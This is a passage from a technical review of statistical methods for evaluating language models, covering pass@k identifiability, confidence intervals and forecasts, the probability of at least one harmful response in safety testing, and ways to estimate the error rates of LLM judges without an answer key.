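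In their proof, however, the number of tasks needed to reach this rate grows roughly like 9ⁿ, because high moments are hard to estimate. Vinayak and colleagues show that maximum likelihood works better and needs no tuning. It matches the 1/n rate when n is at most of order log N, where N is the number of tasks. For larger n, its error shrinks like 1/√(n log N), which is also the best possible rate. Their proof covers n up to about N^(2/9), and they suspect that the result extends further. With 1,000 tasks, √(log N) is about 2.6, so the advantage over raw frequencies in this range is modest. The theory doesn't specify the constants, so an evaluator can't use it to predict how large the error will be on a particular benchmark.

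### What n attempts cannot reveal

A small example shows why even unlimited tasks leave some error. Suppose a model attempts each task twice. The two success-rate distributions below produce identical counts:

| | Two kinds of task | Three kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 18% at 0, 64% at 0.5, 18% at 1 |
| No success in two attempts | 34% | 34% |
| One success | 32% | 32% |
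| Two successes | 34% | 34% |
| pass@2 | 66% | 66% |
| pass@10 | 94.6% | 81.9% |

An evaluator with a million tasks and two attempts at each would have no evidence for one column over the other. The earth mover's distance between the two distributions is 0.264, so any estimate is at least 0.13 from one of them. Across all distributions that fit the counts, pass@10 ranges from 73.5% to 98.4%.

The reason is that each binomial probability is a polynomial in p of degree n. Averaging it over tasks gives a combination of E[p], E[p²], …, E[pⁿ], so the counts contain no information about higher moments. But pass@k depends on the first k moments. For three attempts,

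pass@3 = 3E[p] − 3E[p²] + E[p³]

and two attempts per task supply everything except the last term. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, state the general result as a theorem. If the number of tasks grows while n stays fixed, the counts identify the first n moments of the success-rate distribution and nothing more. They therefore identify pass@k for every k up to n, and an analyst can estimate it without bias as the average over tasks of

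1 − (n − C choose k)/(n choose k)

For every k above n, the number of attempts per task, two distributions of success rates can produce the same distribution of pass and fail counts but different values of pass@k. Adding tasks makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but estimating higher moments requires more attempts per task.

Some distributions can still be determined from a few attempts per task. In the coin example, two flips per coin were enough, because the moments showed that the average of (p − 0.5)² was zero, which is possible only if every coin is fair. Four attempts per task would likewise be enough to conclude that the table above comes from two kinds of task, because they identify the average of (p − 0.2)²(p − 0.8)², which is zero only if every success rate is 0.2 or 0.8. In general, if the tasks have only j different success rates, 2j attempts at each task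 are enough. A real benchmark has as many success rates as tasks, but if most of them are bunched together, the counts can still come close to determining F.

The theorem also limits what evaluators can learn about scaling laws, which describe how failures decline as attempts increase. Singh and Singh compare success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 with success rates that take only a finite number of values, chosen so that both give the same distribution of pass counts at 64 attempts per task. The average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1) for the even spread, which falls like a power of k, but for the finite set it eventually falls exponentially. A benchmark with 64 attempts per task therefore can't show which kind of decline will follow, however many tasks it has.

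### How much is left open on real benchmarks

Brown and colleagues released records in 2024 of language models making 10,000 attempts at each of more than a hundred problems. Singh and Singh used them to find out how much an evaluator with fewer attempts would have been able to say. They treated the observed success frequencies as the true distribution and worked out the counts that an unlimited number of such problems would produce with 16 or 64 attempts each. Then they computed every value of the failure rate at 1,000 attempts (1 − pass@1000) that fits those counts. MATH and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, CodeContests consists of competitive programming problems, and the models are two sizes of Llama 3:

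| Problems and model | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts | Identified set, n = 16 | Identified set, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.73% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.14% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 0.214% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate for the larger model on MATH is more than 2,600 times the lowest. For CodeContests the ratio is only about 1.5, but the range spans 27 percentage points. The range in percentage points matters more for estimating how many problems a model can solve, while the ratio matters more when a system must be almost certain to succeed.

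The sets are far narrower at n = 64, and on GSM8K their width is almost zero. All but one of the 127 GSM8K problems had success rates above 20%, and the model solved the remaining one 13 times in 10,000. Exact counts identify a lone hard problem like this almost perfectly. On MATH, more uncertainty remains because several hard problems with different success rates contribute to the failures.

Singh and Singh found that an analyst can't predict the uncertainty just by looking at problems with success rates between 1/k and 1/n, which matter at k attempts but are rarely solved in n attempts. They built artificial benchmarks with the same nine hard problems and varied only the 119 easy ones. The relative width of the identified set changed by a factor of 28 at n = 16 and by a factor of more than 10¹⁶ at n = 64. Easy problems matter because they contribute to the same moments as the hard ones,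 and an analyst has to separate the two contributions.

The narrow sets at n = 64 assume that the evaluator knows the distribution of counts exactly, to dozens of decimal places. Real counts have sampling error, and small errors in the counts can cause large errors in the extrapolation. The narrow sets are therefore not a good reason to extrapolate from a benchmark with 128 problems.

### Confidence regions for a fixed benchmark

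*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) combines both kinds of uncertainty in one interval. The target is an average over the N tasks actually in the benchmark, such as the share with success rates of at least 50%. The method starts with every possible success-rate distribution, discards those that fit the counts too badly, and reports the lowest and highest target values among the rest.

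To judge the fit, Ye uses T_k, the observed share of tasks with at least k successes. Let P_k(p) be the probability that a task with success rate p has at least k. A candidate distribution predicts that T_k will be the average of P_k(p), called μ_k. The noise in T_k has variance V_k/N, where V_k is the average of P_k(p)(1 − P_k(p)). For a 95% region, the candidate survives if

|T_k − μ_k| ≤ √(2L V_k/N) + L/(3N)

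for every k on a list of about 30 values fixed in advance, with L = ln(40 × the number of values on the list). Both μ_k and V_k are averages over the candidate distribution, which lets linear programming find the extremes.

The method's distinguishing feature is the variance V_k, which excludes differences between tasks because they are not noise when the benchmark is fixed. V_k is therefore small when success rates cluster near 0 and 1, as they tend to on real benchmarks. For a distribution fitted to Brown and colleagues' data, V_k at n = 128 was typically about 6% of the variance that applies to newly drawn tasks.

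Ye proves that the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time for any number of tasks and attempts and any set of success rates. The guarantee covers all such targets at once, including any the analyst picks after seeing the data. The method is very cautious in practice. In simulations, the true distribution failed the test in at most 0.2% of draws, compared with the 5% allowed. The common alternative, the bootstrap, plugs raw frequencies into the target and resamples the tasks. When Ye resampled attempts from Brown and colleagues' data, in some settings the bootstrap interval never contained the true value with 32 attempts per task and contained it only 2% of the time with 128.

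The guarantee makes Ye's intervals wider. One of Ye's targets gives each task full credit if its success rate is at least 1% and proportionally less below that, so it is roughly comparable to pass@100. For 1,022 combinations of problem and model, the interval was 28 points wide with 32 attempts each, 14 points with 128 and 6 points with 512. An existing method, AMARI, gave narrower intervals, 25 points with 32 attempts and 10 with 128, but its guarantee is only approximate and covers one target chosen in advance. AMARI is also the better choice when the benchmark represents a wider population of tasks, because Ye's intervals must then be enlarged and end up about twice as wide. With only 30 tasks, Ye's intervals for this target were 32 to 39 points wide.

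Ye applies the method to two small models that answered 1,060 mathematics problems 128 times each. One is a distilled model, trained to imitate a larger one, and the other is the same model after further training by reinforcement learning. The intervals for three targets were:

| Target | Distilled model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Share solved at least half the time | 56.9% to 65.3% | 67.0% to 72.4% |
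| pass@1024 | 88.5% to 100% | 86.5% to 99.6% |
| Share that the model can ever solve | 89.1% to 100% | 87.1% to 100% |

The further training raised the share of problems the model solves at least half the time by 1.5 to 15.6 percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether such training also shrinks the set of problems a model can solve at all, and these data are not enough to tell whether it did so for this pair of models.

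The last row has no informative upper limit, and no number of attempts would give it one while some problems remain unsolved. A single correct answer proves that a success rate is above zero, assuming the grader is right, so the share of problems solved at least once is a lower bound. But 128 failures only rule out rates above about 2.3%, with 95% confidence, and a model with a 1% success rate on a problem would almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Even after a million failures, the rate could still be one in a billion. Whether a model can ever solve a problem may also be the wrong question, because a model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test can "ever solve" every item.

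### Forecasts that assume a shape

Many analysts avoid the wide intervals by assuming a shape for the success-rate distribution, which has reasonable theoretical support. The chance of failing all k attempts at a single task is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k, yet the average over a benchmark often falls more like a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the hardest tasks. If the share of tasks with success rates below x shrinks like x^α as x approaches zero, the average failure rate eventually falls like k^(−α). The even spread from 0 to 1 is the case α = 1, which gives the 1/(k + 1) above. This explanation relies on an assumption about tasks whose success rates are too low for most evaluations to measure.

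Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a better forecast. The usual practice was to draw a straight line through estimates of pass@k on logarithmic axes. They point out that these estimates come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and that their variances differ. The line can also predict success rates above 100%. Instead, they assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. They fit the parameters directly to the counts, and the forecast is

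pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. They also spend more attempts on the hardest tasks, by always choosing next from the tasks with the fewest successes so far.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method by comparing forecasts from small numbers of attempts with results from 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. For up to 1,000 attempts, their forecasts were closer to the truth than those of the older methods in nearly every setting. This is good evidence that a beta distribution describes the success rates on those benchmarks fairly well. They acknowledge that the real success rates may not follow a beta distribution, so even with unlimited attempts the forecast may not converge to the true pass@k.

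The apparent precision in the n = 2 example comes from assuming a beta distribution. A beta distribution that fits those counts has a = b = 0.89 and predicts a pass@10 of 89.7%, whether the truth is 94.6% or 81.9%. More tasks would shrink the error bar around 89.7% to almost nothing without bringing the forecast any closer to the truth.

Singh and Singh fitted beta distributions to the counts expected from 64 attempts and compared the forecasts with the results from 10,000. For this comparison they smoothed the success frequencies slightly, so that no problem had a rate of exactly zero:

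| Problems and model | Failure rate at 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.56% (5.96% to 7.12%) | 8.73% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.04% (2.68% to 3.37%) | 4.34% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.210% (0.090% to 0.380%) | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |

All four forecasts of pass@1000 are fairly accurate, with errors between 0.2 and 4.2 points. But the GSM8K forecast underestimates the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts by a factor of about 200. The beta distribution fits the 126 easier problems and gives almost no probability to a success rate as low as that of the single hard one. Kazdan and colleagues' tests would not have exposed this error, since they didn't include GSM8K and they scored forecasts by the squared error in pass@k, which is tiny here.

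The beta distribution also assumes that no task has a success rate of exactly zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. In the CodeContests data, 87 of the 140 problems had no success in 10,000 attempts. The forecast implies that the model would eventually solve them all, but Ye's analysis shows that the data aren't enough to tell whether it would.

A mixture of several beta distributions can represent an isolated group of hard tasks. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used a statistical criterion to select between one and four components. They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 attempts per task, using five attempts to predict results for 60. They predicted the chance that all 60 attempts succeed and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. On a benchmark of 3,600 science questions, the mixture's mean error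 over these two measures was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for raw frequencies. On two sets of competition problems, the mean errors were 4.8 and 6.6 points, compared with 12.9 and 14.8 for raw frequencies.

Raw frequencies are a weak baseline, for the reasons given at the start, so these gains don't show that the assumed shape is right. The criterion selected a single beta distribution in every fit to the science questions with five attempts, so the extra flexibility did not contribute to the largest improvement. Tironi and colleagues also found that the unbiased estimator was more accurate once the number of attempts reached the target, and they had no data beyond 80 attempts. In general, testing a parametric forecast justifies trusting it only for the kind of benchmark and range of k tested. A forecast for a million attempts that has been checked only up to a thousand depends almost entirely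 on the assumed shape.

### The chance of at least one harmful response

In safety testing, a "success" can be a harmful response, and pass@k is then the chance that k attempts at a request produce at least one. Developers need this figure for very large k, because users send models an enormous number of requests. A range for it follows from a simple bound in Singh and Singh's paper. For k larger than n,

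pass@n ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@n)^(k/n)

The lower limit holds because extra attempts can't undo a harmful response. The upper limit is what pass@k would be if every request had the same risk.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of a large set of requests, each tried once. If each request were tried 1,000 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer, averaged over requests, could be anywhere from 0.1% to 63%. It is 0.1% if one request in a thousand always gets a harmful answer and the others never do, and 63% if every request has a 0.1% chance of getting one on each attempt. Testing more requests once each doesn't narrow this range.

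Repeating the requests that produced harmful answers can help evaluators estimate how much risk varies between requests. Suppose they tested 10,000 requests, found ten harmful answers, and now repeat each of those ten requests 100 times. If every request has a 0.1% risk, they should see about one more harmful answer in the 1,000 new attempts. If 1% of requests have a 10% risk and the rest have none, they should see about 100. The second result means that only about 1% of requests would ever produce harm, even though it looks more alarming than the first, which points to a 63% chance that any given request would produce harm at least once in 1,000 attempts. Evaluators learn little from the repeats about requests with much lower risks, because those rarely produce a harmful answer in the first round.

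Finding no harmful answers also doesn't rule out a high success rate over many more attempts. If evaluators draw 500 requests at random, try each 16 times and get 8,000 harmless responses, they can be 95% confident that pass@16 is below 0.6%. That bound still allows a pass@1000 of up to 31%.

Forecasts based on a beta distribution give much narrower answers, and the AdvBench results are evidence that they can work for up to 1,000 attempts. But Kazdan and colleagues note that companies need forecasts for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger, and that their own data can't measure success rates below about one in 10,000. Their model also assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same probability of success, which excludes attackers who study each refusal and adapt. Such attackers may succeed much sooner. Grading errors can also make a model appear more harmful than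 it is. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, independently each time, the measured pass@1000 will be 63% for a model that never responds harmfully.

### When the abilities of models are not normal

Analysts face a similar problem when they study how ability varies across models instead of how success varies across tasks. *Item response theory*, which comes from the testing of people, estimates both from one table of passes and failures. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers an item correctly is

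1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Evaluators use such models to rank systems, pick informative questions and find faulty ones. To estimate a and b, the standard method averages over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually the normal. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) names this assumption as one reason why researchers have made little use of item response theory on language model benchmarks.

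The assumption is doubtful for AI because many models share a developer or a training method, so their abilities may form clusters. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the consequences by simulation, where the true abilities and difficulties are known. They took realistic values from six benchmarks, generated data under three item response models, and applied four estimation tools in 18,000 conditions. The classical tools sometimes failed on benchmarks of the size used in AI. The faster tools worked at that size but gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed.

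An analyst could drop the normal assumption and put weights on a grid of abilities, as the maximum likelihood method above does for success rates. This allows the ability distribution to take other shapes, but it does not make up for a shortage of models. AI benchmarks typically have far more items and far fewer test-takers than the exams these tools were designed for, and thirty models provide only thirty draws from the ability distribution, however many questions each one answers. As a practical safeguard, an analyst can simulate a table of the same size with known item parameters and see whether the software recovers them. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also considers this check necessary for data of this kind.

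## Estimating grader errors without an answer key

All these methods take the grader's verdicts as given. Many safety questions, such as whether a response would really help someone commit a crime, have no answer key to check the grader against. Evaluators can learn something about its errors by comparing the verdicts of several graders, but only if they make strong assumptions about how the graders' errors are related.

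### How grading errors change a reported rate

The earlier formula for a measured success rate also applies to harmful responses. If p is the share of responses that are truly harmful, s the grader's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, the reported rate, q, is

q = ps + (1 − p)f = f + (s − f)p

When the true rate rises by one point, the reported rate rises by s − f points. The difference s − f is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate.

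Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If 2% of responses are harmful, the grader correctly flags 1.8% of all responses and wrongly flags 4.9%, so the reported rate is 6.7%. Almost three-quarters of the flagged responses are harmless. If the developer then halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 5.85%, so the fix appears to have removed about an eighth of the harmful responses instead of half.

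Grading errors can also lower a rate. This grader overstates the harmful share when it is below a third and understates it when it is above a third. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give an example with 1,000 responses, 65.0% of which experts judged to be toxic. Three language models, all old by now, reported very different rates:

| Grader | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Reported toxic rate |
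|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 12.9% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.2% | 15.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude-2 | 34.5% | 13.7% | 27.2% |

The formula reproduces all three reported rates. The false-positive rates are similar, so most of the disagreement comes from toxic responses that the weaker graders missed.

False alarms matter more in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The outputs came from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of truly harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than chance. In the case the paper highlights, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's *precision*,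 the share of flagged outputs that were truly harmful. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

The comparison with a coin flip applies only to outputs that the first judge had flagged. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the same judges would do better on a full set of outputs. The precision correction also ignores harmful outputs that the judge missed. The paper's figures for the flagged outputs also conflict. It counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, when the counts imply the reverse.

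A judge's accuracy depends on which model's outputs it marks, and this is the study's most important finding for comparing models. On direct requests without any attack, one judge was right for 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% of those from Gemma 27B. The two sets were balanced, so the difference comes from a change in the judge's error rates. Such changes can make equally safe models appear to differ in safety. Suppose two models both give harmful responses 2% of the time and the grader catches 90% of them. If the grader's false-positive rate is 5% for one model and 3% for the other, their reported rates will be 6.7% and 4.7%.

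### Three graders with independent errors

With one grader, evaluators observe one number, q, but have three unknowns, p, s and f. The grader above would report a rate of 6.7% if the true rate were 2%. A perfect grader would report the same rate if the true rate were 6.7%, and so would a grader with a false-positive rate of 6.7% if no response were harmful.

Adding a second grader gives four combinations of verdicts. Their frequencies sum to 100%, so only three are free to vary, but there are now five unknowns, which are the true rate and two error rates for each grader. Three graders give eight combinations, so there are seven free frequencies and seven unknowns. If the graders' errors are conditionally independent, we can solve for the unknowns.

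Suppose the true rate is 20%, and graders A, B and C have sensitivities of 90%, 80% and 80% and false-positive rates of 10%, 10% and 20%. Among 10,000 responses, the expected counts are:

| Flagged by | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1,152 | 16 | 1,168 |
| A and B | 288 | 64 | 352 |
| A and C | 288 | 144 | 432 |
| B and C | 128 | 144 | 272 |
| A only | 72 | 576 | 648 |
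| B only | 32 | 576 | 608 |
| C only | 32 | 1,296 | 1,328 |
| Nobody | 8 | 5,184 | 5,192 |

The evaluators see only the totals. Write each verdict as 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and let d be a grader's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, so that d is 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C. Under conditional independence, two graders' verdicts are related only because both depend on the truth. Their covariance is therefore

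Cov(A, B) = d_A d_B p(1 − p)

The *third cross-moment*, T, is the average product of the three verdicts after subtracting each grader's mean:

T = d_A d_B d_C p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

From the totals, the evaluators compute a covariance of 0.0896 for A and B, 0.0768 for A and C, and 0.0672 for B and C, and a T of 0.0323. They can then find all seven unknowns:

1. Divide T by the square root of the product of the three covariances. The graders' gaps cancel, leaving r = (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is 1.5 here.
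2. Solve for the true rate: p = ½(1 − r/√(4 + r²)) = ½(1 − 1.5/2.5) = 0.2.
3. To find A's gap, multiply its two covariances and divide by the covariance of B and C. This gives d_A² p(1 − p) = 0.1024, and dividing by 0.16 gives d_A² = 0.64, so d_A is 0.8.
4. A flags 26% of responses, so its false-positive rate is 0.26 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.10 and its sensitivity is 0.90. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for B and C.

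A second solution, in which 80% of responses are harmful and every grader tends to flag the harmless ones, fits the totals equally well. This is because swapping the words "harmful" and "harmless" doesn't change any verdict. Evaluators have to rule it out by assuming that the graders are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the labelling that agrees better with the majority vote.

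Majority voting is simpler but less accurate. It would give a harmful rate of 22.2% here because it counts every response flagged by two graders as harmful, even though more than half of the 272 flagged only by B and C are harmless.

The three-grader method needs more data when harm is rare. With 1,000 responses, its standard error for the true rate of 20% is about 2.0 points, compared with 1.3 if the evaluators knew every true label. If the true rate were 2% and the graders stayed the same, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, almost as large as the rate. Evaluators would need roughly 10,000 responses to reduce the standard error to half a point.

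### More graders, or only two

The usual way to fit such a model is an algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It handles any number of graders and more than two categories, and graders don't all have to mark every response. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out for language-model graders. For yes/no verdicts the steps are:

1. Give each response a starting probability of being harmful, such as the share of graders who flagged it.
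2. Estimate the true rate as the average of these probabilities. Estimate each grader's sensitivity as the share of responses it flagged when each response counts in proportion to its probability of being harmful. For the false-positive rate, weight by the probability of being harmless.
3. Use these estimates and Bayes' rule to update the probability for each response. If H is the set of graders who flagged it, the new probability is proportional to p times s for each grader in H and 1 − s for each of the others. The probability of being harmless is proportional to 1 − p times the matching factors f and 1 − f.
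4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In the example, the first pass estimates the true rate at 27.3%, the average of the three reported rates. The second gives 26.5%, and later passes fall towards 20%. At that point, a response flagged by A and C has a 67% probability of being harmful and one flagged by B and C has 47%, so the algorithm also weights the graders' votes by reliability.

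The same paper recommends the algorithm when three or more raters vary in reliability and agree only modestly. But graders can disagree on many items and still make the same mistakes on others, so modest agreement is not evidence of conditional independence.

Two graders are enough if both mark the same two sets of responses and the sets have different true rates. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) traces this design to a 1980 paper by Hui and Walter on medical tests. The six unknowns are the graders' two sensitivities, their two false-positive rates and the two true rates. Each set has three free frequencies, which give three equations. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) explains that the second set supplies the missing equations.

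Suppose graders A and B also mark a second set in which half the responses are harmful. A's reported rate rises from 26% to 50% and B's from 24% to 45%. Each rise equals the grader's gap times the difference between the true rates. Dividing the covariance in each set by the product of the two rises, 0.24 × 0.21, therefore removes the gaps:

first set: 0.0896/0.0504 = 1.78 = p₁(1 − p₁)/(p₂ − p₁)²
second set: 0.1400/0.0504 = 2.78 = p₂(1 − p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)²

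The solution is p₁ = 20% and p₂ = 50%, again up to swapping the labels.

This design requires each grader to have the same error rates in both sets, as well as conditional independence. Outputs from two different models, or from ordinary users and attackers, are likely to have different true rates, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy also varied with these conditions. If A's false-positive rate were 20% in the second set instead of 10%, the method would estimate true rates of 23% and 58%. It is safer to split similar outputs from one model by a variable that changes how often harm occurs but not how hard it is to recognise, although such a variable may be hard to find.

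### When graders make the same mistakes

Now suppose B and C sometimes make the same mistakes, perhaps because wording that misleads one also misleads the other. Let this add 0.02 to their covariance among both harmful and harmless responses, while each grader's own error rates stay the same. Their overall covariance rises from 0.0672 to 0.0872, and nothing else in the calculation changes. An evaluator who still assumes independence gets these results:

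| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 22.5% |
| Gap for A | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Gap for B | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gap for C | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A has not changed, but it now looks worse than B. The method treats the extra agreement between B and C as evidence that both are accurate, and it attributes more error to A because A agrees with them less often. The shared errors amount to a correlation of only 0.13 among harmful responses and 0.17 among harmless ones. The evaluator cannot detect the mistake from the data, because with seven unknowns and seven frequencies, the wrong solution fits the totals perfectly. More responses would only make the evaluator more confident in that solution.

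Measured correlations are considerably higher. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items came from MNLI, a standard test, and each had labels from 100 people, whose majority choice counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula used earlier for related questions then gives the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as the nine:

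9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. The Dawid and Skene algorithm did slightly worse than the majority vote, getting 70.7% of items right.

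Using models from different companies did not remove the correlation between judges. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Some of these shared mistakes may be defensible readings of the question, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and the nine models may be rejecting only a narrow human majority. But this can't explain most of the result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. They were worth 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance. All the judges have since been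 superseded, and newer models could be either more alike or less alike.

If B and C in the example shared errors with a correlation of 0.39, the method would estimate A's gap at 0.57, B's at 0.86 and C's at 0.74, so A would look like the worst of the three graders even though it is the best.

We can test the method on real verdicts using the toxicity data, because Chen and colleagues publish how often each combination of verdicts occurred. Applying the four steps above to those frequencies gives an estimated toxic rate of 51.4%, with a standard error of about 2.7 points, whereas the experts' labels give 65.0%. The method also estimates GPT-4's sensitivity at 97% instead of 79.5%. All seven estimates are valid probabilities, so nothing looks wrong. The method fails here because GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were both wrong on 13.8% of the responses, while independent errors would have coincided on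 only 5.2%. Most of the shared errors were toxic responses that both models passed, which the method counts as harmless.

### Asking one model many times

Evaluators often ask one judge for several verdicts on each response instead of using several judges. Three verdicts would be enough to find p, s and f if they were conditionally independent, since the number of flags per response has three free frequencies. But they probably aren't independent, because a judge that misreads a response once is likely to misread it again.

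Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models on whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with the correct one. Each model gave ten verdicts on each item under each of three prompts. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, among items with the same true label, ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten verdicts were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated judge, another ten would have added less than 0.01 of an independent verdict.

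Because of this consistency, a model that assumes independence underestimates how often the judge errs. When a judge gives the same verdict ten times, the model's estimate of its error rate is close to zero. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, the model underestimated the sum of the two error rates, by a median of 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate never contained the value computed from human labels.

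Zhang and Martinez replace it with a *beta-binomial latent class model*, where "latent class" means that the true label is unobserved. Each item has its own probability of being flagged, drawn from a beta distribution with mean s if the true label is positive and f if it is negative. An extra parameter, ρ, describes how strongly verdicts on the same item are correlated. Because ρ must also be estimated, three verdicts per item are no longer enough. Four can leave two solutions, and five are enough for almost all parameter values.

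On the balanced data, the new model's 95% intervals contained the true false-positive rate in 90% of settings, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average, about half the possible range. On the harder data, where 29% of answers in the full benchmark are correct, coverage was 57%. Most of the misses there came from settings in which the judge wasn't given the correct answer and flagged wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The model can't represent such a judge because it assumes that s exceeds f in order to rule out the swapped solution.

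Simulations with known error rates show that the model also greatly underestimates error when correlations are high. The two error rates summed to 25 points, and each item had ten verdicts. The model underestimated the sum by 1.6 points at ρ = 0.5 and by 18.7 points at ρ = 0.9, where its intervals contained the true value 36% of the time. Six of the seven judges had correlations above 0.7 on the balanced data with the standard prompt.

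The method also relies on the beta shape to separate the two kinds of item. Repeated verdicts show how the probability of a flag varies across items, with the same limits as for success rates, but not which of the items that the judge always flags are truly harmful. The method infers this from the beta distributions, which tie the number of items on which the judge is consistently wrong to the number on which its verdicts vary. If some harmless responses mislead the judge every time for a reason specific to them, the data look the same as if those responses were harmful.

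### Contradictions that reveal errors

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) uses verdict counts to write exact equations about the responses at hand, without assuming a distribution. With three graders, each of the eight counts equals a polynomial in the true rate and the graders' accuracies. Solving these equations gives the formula for p above, with the same two candidate solutions.

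Corrada-Emmanuel is mainly interested in what happens when the graders' errors are not independent. Majority voting always returns a plausible rate, however wrong it is, whereas the algebraic solution can return impossible values, such as a rate above 100% or the square root of a negative number. For example, if B and C had a negative covariance while A's covariances with both were positive, step 3 would make the square of A's gap negative, which proves that the errors were not independent.

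He used such failures to discard sets of three classifiers whose errors were too closely related, and on three standard datasets the estimates from the remaining sets were sometimes within 1% of the true values. But he acknowledges that even small correlations between errors are still a problem. Sensible estimates are therefore weak evidence that the errors are independent, as the toxicity data confirm. The estimates are especially unstable when a grader is close to chance, because the formulas divide by its covariances, which are then close to zero.

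A later method makes no assumption of independence. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two graders who disagree can't both be right. Suppose two graders give different yes/no verdicts on 30 of 100 responses. One of them is wrong each time, so at least one has made 15 or more errors. If the evaluators require 90% accuracy, they know that at least one grader falls short, though not which. Linear programming extends this reasoning to larger panels and to separate accuracy requirements for each label.

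This logic gives certain conclusions but misses most errors. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) points out that it can never detect when graders agree on a wrong answer. In the toxicity data, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo disagreed on 17.5% of responses, which proves only that at least one of them had an error rate of 8.75% or more. Their actual error rates were 17.8% and 27.3%. An alarm is therefore a good reason to stop trusting a panel of graders, but a panel shouldn't be trusted just because it raises no alarm.

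### Bounds without independence

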